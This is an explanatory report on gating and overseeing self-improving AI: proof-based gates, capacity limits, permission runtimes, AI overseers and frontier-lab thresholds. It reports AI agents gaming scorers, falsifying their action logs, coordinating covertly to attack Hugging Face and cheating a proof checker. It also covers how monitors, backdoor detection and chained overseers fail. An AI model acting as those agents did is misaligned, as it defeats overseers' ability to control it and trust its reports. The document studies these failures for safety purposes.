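An agent that can rewrite itself can remove any goal, limit or promise it started with, unless something checks each rewrite first. Several designs therefore include a gate, a test that every change must pass before the system adopts it. A gate can protect the system's goals, its competence, or the balance of power between it and other agents, but protecting one of these may do nothing to protect the other two.

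### Proof before every rewrite

The strictest gate is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that runs two programs side by side. One acts on the world, and the other searches for proofs about the machine itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that

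utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the old code and searching on

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the old code might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The new code may replace anything, including the proof searcher. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the old one.

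The Gödel machine therefore preserves its goal as written, which may differ from what the writer meant. It preserves its competence only as far as that serves the goal. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead the machine to accept a harmful rewrite.

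Finding a proof can take an enormous amount of computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If there are ten possible instructions and the program that finds the right proof is 20 instructions long, that program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If it needs a thousand steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second could take over three million years to reach the proof. The machine can speed up its own searcher, but it must first prove that the speed-up is worthwhile.

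It must also skip any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. That rules out most of what AI researchers do, since they usually learn whether a new training method works by trying it. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proofs with tests for this reason.

### Why a system cannot simply trust its own proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper problem in 2013. Suppose an AI takes an action only if its proof system proves the action safe, and it is considering a more capable successor that would follow the same rule and use the same proof system.

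1. The AI can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't predict in detail what a more capable system will do. It needs a general argument that they will all be safe.
2. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To conclude that the actions will be safe, it has to prove that whatever the proof system proves safe really is safe.
3. Löb's theorem, which makes two DUPOC programs cooperate, now gets in the way. If the proof system can show that an action would be safe if it had a proof of its safety, then it can prove outright that the action is safe.
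4. A proof system that could show this for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including a disastrous one. A sound proof system can't do that, so the AI can't approve its successor.

The AI could approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor could only approve a successor with an even weaker system. An AI that starts with ten such levels of trust has none left after ten rewrites. Faster theorem provers would shorten the search for proofs but would not remove this obstacle.

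The problem affects the Gödel machine too. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering whether to rewrite its code can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. Some edits may avoid this problem. For example, if a rewrite only makes the machine faster, it may be enough to prove that the old and new code give the same answers.

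The same work offers a partial fix in which the successor can think but not act. The original agent then has to accept only particular conclusions, rather than declare all the successor's future judgements correct. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean barring the machine from rewriting part of its code, so it could no longer modify itself without restriction.

Other researchers have changed the logic or moved away from proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include sentences that refer to themselves, and it constructs two logics that avoid this. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies agents that maximise expected utility and gives basic results on which of their properties "tile", or persist from one version to the next. These results show that self-trust need not be contradictory,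 but they don't yet provide a gate for a system built on a large language model, because nobody can state precisely enough what such a model will do.

### A required gain and a limit on capacity

Testing takes less effort than proof, but tests can become inadequate for a system that keeps changing itself. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when this happens.

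Their result depends on capacity, which measures how many patterns a family of predictors can fit. The usual measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible yes-or-no labelling. If a family can match any labelling of 1,000 examples, a perfect score on them is no evidence that the predictor will get the next one right. A family is learnable if, given enough examples from any source, a learner will with high probability come close to the family's best predictor.

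Now let G be the set of all predictors that a system could reach by following its own rule for changing itself. Wang and colleagues proved that G is learnable if and only if there is a finite number K such that

capacity of G ≤ K

If there is such a limit, a large enough sample makes the measured error close to the true error for every reachable predictor at once. Without one, some reachable predictors can fit any labels on a sample of any size. The limit has to cover all the predictors the system can reach, taken together, because infinitely many families can together fit anything even when each contains a single predictor and so has a capacity of zero.

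A system can exceed any limit through edits that each look sensible. In one of the paper's examples, a learner sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It raises the degree by one whenever that improves its score on the data it has. A polynomial of degree d has a capacity of d + 1, so capacity grows without end if higher degrees keep improving the score. By contrast, a new training procedure that chooses among the same polynomials leaves capacity unchanged.

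The Two-Gate rule prevents this. The system may adopt an edit only if it passes both of these tests:

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

new predictors belong to a fixed family with capacity ≤ K

Here τ is the real improvement required, and ε is the most by which measured error is likely to differ from true error for any predictor in the permitted family. The rule subtracts ε twice because the old predictor may have been unlucky on the validation data and the new one lucky. Up to a constant factor,

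ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

Suppose K is 6, which permits polynomials up to degree 5. With 10,000 validation examples, a δ of 5 per cent and the constant set to 1, ε is 0.03. If τ is 0.01, an edit must reduce the measured error by at least 0.07. The current system uses degree 2 and has an error of 0.25. The table shows how the rule would treat three possible edits.

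| Edit | Capacity | New error | Reduction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise degree to 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Reject, gain too small |
| Raise degree to 4 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Accept |
| Raise degree to 9 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | Reject, above the cap |

There is at least a 95 per cent chance that every accepted edit in the series reduces the true error by at least 0.01. The rule thus guards against a loop that tries 99 useless changes and keeps the few that look better by chance. It also limits the number of edits. If the true error starts at 0.25 and the best permitted predictor has an error of 0.05, the system can make at most 20.

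But the rule also rejects real improvements. A gain of five points on 10,000 examples would convince most researchers, but the system would need 22,500 examples before the rule accepted it. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its strongest agents on 200 tasks. With that many, an edit would have to reduce the error by about 43 points, even if K were only 6. With a capacity of a billion, the system would need more than a trillion examples to keep ε at 0.03.

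Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern models often perform far better on new data than such worst-case bounds suggest. Their theorem is about what can be guaranteed, and a system may keep learning well without a guarantee. They leave open how to measure capacity when an agent changes its model, tools and memory together. The proof also assumes that examples keep coming from the same source, which is rarely true for an agent that deals with rivals.

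The rule protects competence on the validation task but does not check the system's goals, so a system with a harmful goal could pass both tests. The rule may also favour agents that are already ahead, because the cap can rise with the amount of training data.

Finally, the system must not be able to weaken the gate. An agent that seeks higher scores has a reason to loosen a rule that blocks high-scoring edits. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, having something outside the system enforce it, or requiring every edit to the gate to preserve the capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gate.

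### A runtime that limits what new code may do

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) built *L3M*, a form of outside enforcement, at Amazon. L3M is a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's requests and returns the results. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs.

A person decides what an agent may do, such as edit one folder or visit certain websites. The runtime then creates a token for each permission. Any operation on files or the network requires the matching token, and the agent can't make tokens itself.

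Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that can extend itself by writing new tools without expanding its authority. The runtime loads a tool only if it uses approved components, declares the permissions it needs, and needs none that the agent lacks. For example, an agent that can already read a project's files could add a tool that searches them for unfinished work. A tool that tried to fetch a web page without declaring network access would fail the check. An agent can also create other agents, but they start with permissions no wider than its own, and it has to lend them part of its budget of model calls.

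The proofs cover individual checks, such as the one that keeps a file tool inside its folder, but not the whole runtime, which also relies on the compiler, the operating system and the person who grants permissions. An attacker who takes over the model can still do harm within those permissions. If a person gives the agent an unrestricted command line, most of the guarantees no longer apply.

Eisenach and colleagues tested how restricting an agent's tools affects its performance on 37 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 solved 59.5 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code with permission checks turned off, and 41.7 per cent in L3M with a command line and no review. They attribute this gap to software they had not yet tuned. The figure fell to 27.0 per cent when the agent had only tools whose effects it could undo or whose reach a person had limited in advance. The drop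 from 41.7 to 27.0 per cent is the better estimate of the restriction's effect. Tools that the agent wrote for itself contributed only about three percentage points, so the test offers little evidence about how the runtime would perform under rapid self-improvement.

Limits on an agent's authority come closer to limiting its power than a test score does. An agent that becomes much better at hacking still can't reach a rival's computers through L3M unless its permissions allow it. But the company that owns the agent sets those permissions and can widen them at any time.

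### Evaluators, human approval and rollback

Requiring a proof for each change can fail as a safeguard if the system controls what has to be proved. L3M's source code won't build if a change breaks one of its theorems, but it will build if the change also weakens the theorem enough that it still holds. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the optimiser control the specifications and tests. Zelikman and colleagues did much the same with STOP's budget limits.

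A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable between versions, but a system can exploit its flaws without editing it, as the robotics agent did by stopping on the edge of a sphere. A fixed evaluator can also teach the system something harmful. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who ran Hyperagents with a fixed evaluator. Some of the practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects, so the meta agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

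A person who read each new version might have noticed that instruction. Human approval can catch changes that no test covers, including changes to goals, if the reviewer understands them. L3M ties approval of some files to their exact contents. When a person approves a build script, the runtime records a fingerprint of it, so any later edit cancels the approval.

The drawback is that review slows improvement. A day of review after each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would have stretched its two-week run to 94 days. Reviewing every tenth round would have cut that to 22 days, but the reviewer would have had to check ten rounds of edits at once. The relative delay grows as rounds get shorter, since a day's review makes a one-hour round take 25 times as long.

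Having a second model review risky actions first can save human time. In the L3M tests, a person would have had to settle a disagreement on only 2.4 per cent of the reviewed commands. The review had no clear effect on the success rate but required about 85 per cent more model calls.

People can also approve the wrong thing. Demski warns that an AI might remove safeguards by manipulating people as well as by rewriting code. Pu and colleagues point out that oversight weakens if a system can change the procedures for auditing and rollback.

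Rollback returns the system to an earlier version after a change turns out badly. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" regularly undid self-modifications if the learner's reward had not risen faster since it made them. Such a method keeps any harmful change that increases reward. L3M saves a file before an agent edits it and can restore the saved copy, but it can't recall a message or a program that has left the computer. A company may also be reluctant to roll back if it discovers a harmful instruction 30 versions late, because it would lose all the progress made since then unless it could remove the instruction separately.

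### A test for relative power

All these gates examine one system at a time, whereas balance depends on how that system compares with others.

| Gate | Goals | Competence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Preserves the written goal | Only where it serves that goal | Not tested |
| Two-Gate rule | Not tested | Protects it on the validation task | Not tested |
| Limited permissions | Not tested | Not tested | Limits what the agent can do, but not its owner |
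| Fixed evaluator | Only what its tests cover | Protects it on its own tasks | Not tested |
| Human approval | If reviewers recognise a change | If reviewers recognise a loss | Only if reviewers know how rivals are doing |
| Rollback | If somebody notices in time | If somebody notices in time | Can't reverse effects on others |

An edit that makes a company's research twice as fast could destroy the balance of power. It could still pass every gate in the table if it left the system's goals unchanged, improved its scores and needed no new permissions.

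A further gate could set a maximum lead. In Gan's model of diffusion, the gap settles at (v − a)/d, where v and a are the leader's and the follower's own research speeds and d is the monthly rate of copying. If the gap must not exceed G, an edit passes only if the leader's new speed satisfies

v ≤ a + dG

With a at 1, d at 0.1 and G at 60, the highest permitted speed is 7. A leader moving at 5 could adopt an edit that raised its speed to 7 but not one that raised it to 10. The leader would have a reason to share its methods, because sharing enough to raise d to 0.15 would raise the limit to 10 and allow the faster edit.

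Each quantity is hard to measure. To estimate v, the tester has to measure how much an edit speeds up later improvement, using a swap test of the old and new improvers on equal compute. The tester also has to add up edits from a fixed baseline, because ten edits that each raise speed by 7 per cent nearly double it. If returns to research are high enough for speed to keep rising, the limit must be recalculated often. Both a and d depend on work that rivals keep secret, and a follower could understate its own speed to hold the leader back. G has to reflect power as well as capability. A gap is tolerable if the others could still defend themselves in time or together outweigh the leader, given everyone's chips, money and weapons.

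The leader can't run this test alone, because it can't see inside its rivals. Whoever runs it needs confidential access to several competitors, and would hold information that each of them would want about the others.

### Whether gates favour the careless

Gates take time, so a careful developer may fall behind one that skips them. Suppose two developers are level and could each advance 10 units a month, but gates slow the careful one to 8. After a year it trails by 24 units. If it also closes a tenth of the gap each month by copying, the gap settles at 20 units, which is two months of its rival's progress. If capability speeds up research enough, the gap will keep growing despite the copying.

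The effect on the balance of power depends on which agent uses the gates. A leader that is 60 units ahead could use them, slow from 10 units a month to 8, and still stay ahead of a follower moving at 10 for 30 months. Its slower pace would also make the balance safer. If only the follower uses gates, the leader's lead grows.

Some gates also slow development less than the objection assumes. Review in the L3M tests lengthened the average successful attempt from about 25 minutes to between 28 and 30. Storing old versions and locking the evaluator should add even less time. Careful testing can save work, because a developer that keeps every change with a higher score will build on some changes that did nothing or did harm. A developer can also reserve slow human review for edits to the improver, the evaluator and the gates, since those edits affect every later round.

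None of this protects a careful developer if a careless one loses control of its AI. The careful developer's gates apply only to its own system, so it would face a fast-growing rival AI that no gate had checked. The careful developer therefore has a strong interest in rules that make its competitors use gates too, even if it is in the lead.

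## Test whether other agents can act as overseers

People review changes too slowly to keep up with rounds of self-improvement that last an hour. One response is to build a balance of power deliberately, with other AI systems that examine the self-improving system at its own speed and report any change that makes it dangerous. These overseers could be less powerful overall, but they would need enough skill to spot what is wrong with its work.

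Overseers must also be independent enough not to miss the same things, and motivated to report what they find. Independence is easy to overestimate. Suppose three overseers each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.1 per cent of harmful changes get past all three. But if half of each overseer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5 per cent get past all three, and adding more overseers with the same blind spot would not bring that below 5 per cent.

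### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. They treated oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Chess players have ratings based on their results, and in the same way each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If those ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

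1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. It wins 36 per cent of the time if it is 100 points behind, 24 per cent at 200, 9 per cent at 400 and 1 per cent at 800. If an agent starts with the same rating as a fixed overseer and gains 100 points with each version, the overseer wins 9 per cent of the time after four versions.

General ability is rated separately, on a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. In the researchers' model, extra general ability helps in a given contest only above a minimum level. From there, skill rises linearly with general ability until the player is as good as the contest allows. The slope can differ between the two roles, so a 400-point gap in general ability may mean a larger or smaller gap in the contest itself.

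Engels and colleagues ran four contests and used the fitted lines to estimate the Guard's chance of beating a Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates include a chain of overseers wherever one improves the Guard's chance.

| Contest | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | Guards gain more than Houdinis | 13.5% |
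| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Only Guards gain | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Houdinis gain more than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards gain, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four contests, success generally falls as the gap widens.

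Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to checking an AI's edits to itself, so its pattern is discouraging. However, the more able Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding the ones that did. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their matches against the weakest Guards, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10 per cent for the Guard.

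### When a chain of overseers helps

A weak overseer can check a slightly stronger AI, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target AI. The gap in capability is smaller at each step than if the weak overseer checked the target directly, but the method works only if every check does.

Suppose the target is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. Suppose also that a Guard would be 600 points ahead of an equally able Houdini. With a single check, the Guard is 400 points behind and has a 9 per cent chance of winning. With two links, each Guard faces a Houdini only 500 points more able, so it is 100 points ahead and wins 64 per cent of the time. Both links hold 41 per cent of the time. The chance that every link holds rises to 61 per cent with four links and 62 per cent with six, then falls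 because each extra link can also fail.

Without the 600-point advantage, a single check succeeds 0.3 per cent of the time and a chain of four succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. So a chain can help only if overseers already have an advantage at equal ability. Engels and colleagues likewise find that a single step seems best in contests that favour the Houdini.

These calculations assume that each link fails independently. But an AI that deceives its overseer becomes the next overseer in the chain, and it may let others through. The models in the study misbehaved only because their prompts told them to, and all are old by December 2026. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a current overseer would succeed.

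Self-improvement also makes oversight harder because every new version needs another check. Engels and colleagues consider a case where a single failure means losing control permanently. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of keeping control drops to one half after 69 checks. With one check a month, that takes nearly six years. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 69 rounds in about 12 days, so with one check per round at that pace, the chance would drop to one half in 12 days.

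### Evaluators that improve alongside the agent

An improving agent can outgrow a fixed evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluator improve too. Its name refers to biology's Red Queen hypothesis, that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The system divides its search into periods called epochs.

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent.
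2. Meanwhile, the system edits its own code to produce new evaluators as well as new agents.
3. At the end of the epoch, it compares the new evaluators with the current one on a fixed set of examples, called the anchor, whose correct answers come from people or objective tests.
4. The evaluator with the best score on the anchor takes over, and the current one stays if there is a tie.
5. After a replacement, the system discards every score that depended on the old evaluator, so it never mixes two standards.

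The anchor limits how much worse an evaluator can get. If each measured score is within 2 points of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than its predecessor.

The best evidence that this works comes from programming, where executable tests still checked the code alongside the evolving reviewer. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the system's coding agent passed 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks. An agent from a comparable search with a fixed evaluator passed 75.0 per cent, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8 per cent at the same low reasoning effort.

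Scientific papers have no such tests. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers from the system's best writer, compared with 21.8 per cent from the fixed-evaluator search's writer. But the reviewers disagreed so much that one accepted 1 per cent of the second writer's papers and another accepted 64 per cent. No human reviewer saw any of the papers, so it is unclear whether they got better or only more acceptable to AI reviewers.

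The choice of judge changed which system scored higher on mathematical proofs. The system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a human-designed system at 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved in the same search, the prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. Both differences are well within the margin of error, but they fit what we would expect if a judge and the agent it judges drift together, with the agent scoring best under the judge that shaped it.

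### Why an anchor is not full independence

Iacob and colleagues found that a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To counter this bias in their own system, they collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of each kind of paper and agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions in the anchor.

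This removes a visible preference, but nobody had established that the collected papers were bad, so a reviewer would have lost points for correctly accepting a good one. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and checking that requires a trustworthy judge of the AI's papers.

The agent and evaluator also ran on the same language model. In the DeepSWE experiment, 83 per cent of accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared. Sharing code makes the search efficient because one edit can improve both, but a bad edit can also damage both. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore require an audit to use fresh tasks and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development. A grader from the same model family as the judge might share those errors.

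Overseers of a leading company face the same trade-off. The model best able to understand the company's newest system is often another of its own models, which may share its flaws. A rival's model is more independent, but the larger the company's lead, the weaker that model is by comparison. As long as the top companies' released models stay as close in capability as they were in late 2026, a rival's model could plausibly do the job. If one company pulled far ahead, outside overseers would be needed more but would be less able to do the job.

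### The complaints nobody read in time

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which some agents tried to act as overseers without being asked. Google DeepMind placed 100 agents, all running on the same Gemini model, in a simulated mathematics conference and gave them 71 conjectures to prove. The agents could exchange messages and study a shared library of accepted proofs. DeepMind told them that the system would detect any cheating.

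The agents solved 37 problems legitimately in the first hour. Then one found a way to get credit for fake proofs, and others learned it from the library. In less than half an hour, the system had accepted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems. Nine per cent of the agents cheated willingly, and another 5 per cent joined in after first refusing. A further 24 per cent objected, and 62 per cent never noticed.

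The objectors audited the library, warned others and filed complaints. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) adds that one objector sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The agents thought the complaints channel reached the organisers directly, but the researchers read it only after the run. So some agents were able and willing to act as overseers by reporting the problem, but none had the authority to stop it.

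The rules also gave agents little reason to object. Each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first, so an agent that spent time auditing lost the chance to earn credit. Some agents changed their minds after seeing others cheat without consequence. Still, the split among copies of one model shows that a shared origin doesn't always produce the same behaviour.

The warnings might have worked if the system had let them through sooner. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some evidence that timing matters. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Working alone, 7 per cent cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated too. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 per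 cent still cheated if the record didn't show whether the teammate's cheat had been accepted, but 82 per cent did if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

Detecting a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Most of them would have seen it marked as rejected. Agents can learn how to cheat from a rejected change, so an oversight system may also need to keep rejected work out of shared memory.

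Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model and usually planted the first cheat, so these rates may not apply to other models or work.

### Separate agents that acted as a group

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly supposedly separate agents can become a group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

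Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They joined mainly because they expected it to reveal how the scorer worked, but also because they tended to help their peers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board soon took part.

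This case counts against any oversight scheme that treats agents as independent because they run on separate computers. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. The agents also had the same kind of task and the same incentive to get a passing score. However, OpenAI had not appointed them to watch one another, so this was not a failure of an oversight scheme.

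The agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Every case it saw was an obvious small test, but it could not rule out subtler cases. An overseer that relies on such records needs a copy that the agents can't alter.

METR's own investigation faced the problem of shared origins. Its staff had only six days on site to read many long transcripts, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the activity. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, the first analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from other agents in the group. METR saw no sign that its AI analysts had lied,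 but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

People had missed earlier signs too. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, reset the affected system and restarted the work on 7 July. New agents were communicating again within a day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but that OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July. The company accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that security controls must be independent of one another.

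### Signs that the overseers are failing

The best way to look for shared blind spots is to plant faults and see which ones each overseer misses. Suppose two overseers each miss 10 out of 100 planted faults. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss about one fault. If they both miss the same eight, the second overseer adds very little. This test is better than checking whether the overseers come from different developers, because models from different companies can learn the same mistakes from similar data.

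Shared incentives are harder to measure, but evaluators can find out what an overseer gains or loses by objecting. It has little reason to object if it earns credit only when the project advances, or if the developer can replace it with a more lenient overseer. A rival's overseer, however, benefits both from finding real faults and from inventing faults that slow the leader down. Its reports should therefore contain evidence that a third party can check.

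A drill can show whether anyone reads the reports. An inspector sends a realistic alarm at an unannounced time and measures how long someone takes to stop the system. The person reading the reports may be an employee or an outside assessor placed in the company, but must have the authority to stop the system. If a problem can spread in half an hour and the response takes a day, the reports will help investigators afterwards but won't protect anyone.

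Developers can repeat the planted-fault test for each version, using faults written by the newest model, to detect a growing gap in ability. An overseer that catches 90 per cent of the faults, then 80, then 65 is falling behind the models it oversees, even if it reports no more problems than before. A lack of reported problems is then weak evidence that the system is safe, and a developer that relies on the overseer should stop adopting changes until it has caught up.

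## Limit the leader's pace or keep rivals level

Gates and overseers check the changes one developer's system makes to itself. Rules can also slow whichever developer or state is ahead, or keep the others close behind. Such a rule can change how fast the leader's capability grows, how long its lead is, how quickly its improvements spread, or how hard or risky it is to attack a rival. A rule that changes none of these may still help by showing others how large a lead has become.

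### Thresholds for AI-led research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes dangerous levels of AI capability and what the company will do when its AI reaches them. All three cover AI that does AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as one reason that automated research could bring "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stresses that new risks could appear faster than the company's oversight can catch them. The Google DeepMind entries below come from the September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

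| Company and level | What counts as crossing | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly through automation, and looks set to accelerate further | Outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and a delay in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
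| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration and automation | AI use substantially speeds up AI progress, or a model could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

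Anthropic measures a doubling in the pace of progress by results rather than by researchers' productivity. If better chips and better algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which puts the company very near this threshold. Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that an earlier version of the threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

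These thresholds detect acceleration rather than a dangerous lead. If AI doubles a company's pace and the pace then levels off, the company might never meet Anthropic's test, which also requires that the trend seem likely to bring more acceleration. Yet a rival at the old pace would fall another year behind every year. OpenAI's speed test needs several months of evidence. Three months at five times the 2024 pace produce 15 months of progress, so a rival still at the 2024 pace would be a year further behind by the time the test was met. The test for a superhuman research agent could give an earlier warning, but it is harder to apply.

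OpenAI also decides whether it has crossed its own line. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It adds that OpenAI had never defined which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. This matters because the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies those safeguards.

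### When OpenAI reached a Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might reach a Critical threshold, though for cybersecurity. In July, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) had asked why it still rated its newest model only High.

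According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the two events the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped other work that did not meet new security rules. It also began monitoring all tool use by Astra, which takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If both draw on a fixed supply of chips, 100 units of computing power support about 83 units of monitored work.

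OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the determination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the Critical rating and lists the safeguards, including encrypted copies of the model and an alignment test that the model must pass before internal use. The threshold therefore led to substantial changes, but the company could meet its requirements within weeks, by its own judgement. A Critical rating for self-improvement might delay a leader just as briefly, without reducing its lead by much.

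### What a pause buys

Anthropic went further by slowing down without having crossed a threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

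Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's other research continues and competitors have not stopped. The delay might do more to change who leads, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models are only about three and a half weeks apart at Anthropic's recent pace.

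The 14-day wait may matter more if development speeds up, because it adds a fixed time to each cycle. Burtsev shows that a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R, the reproduction number, per cycle. If R is 1.14 and a new model arrives every 12 weeks, a lead could grow by up to 76 per cent in a year without the wait and 63 per cent with it. With a new model every two weeks, it could grow by a factor of up to about 30 without the wait and about 5.5 with it. Ord proved that unlimited growth in finite time requires cycles to shrink towards zero, and a minimum wait prevents this for any improvement it covers. Anthropic's wait covers new frontier models, so a company with the same rule could still let an existing model rewrite its scaffold every hour.

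### Slowing alone and slowing together

Rivals may overtake a company that slows down alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

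Two conditional promises to delay replaced it, and both apply to models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safeguards.

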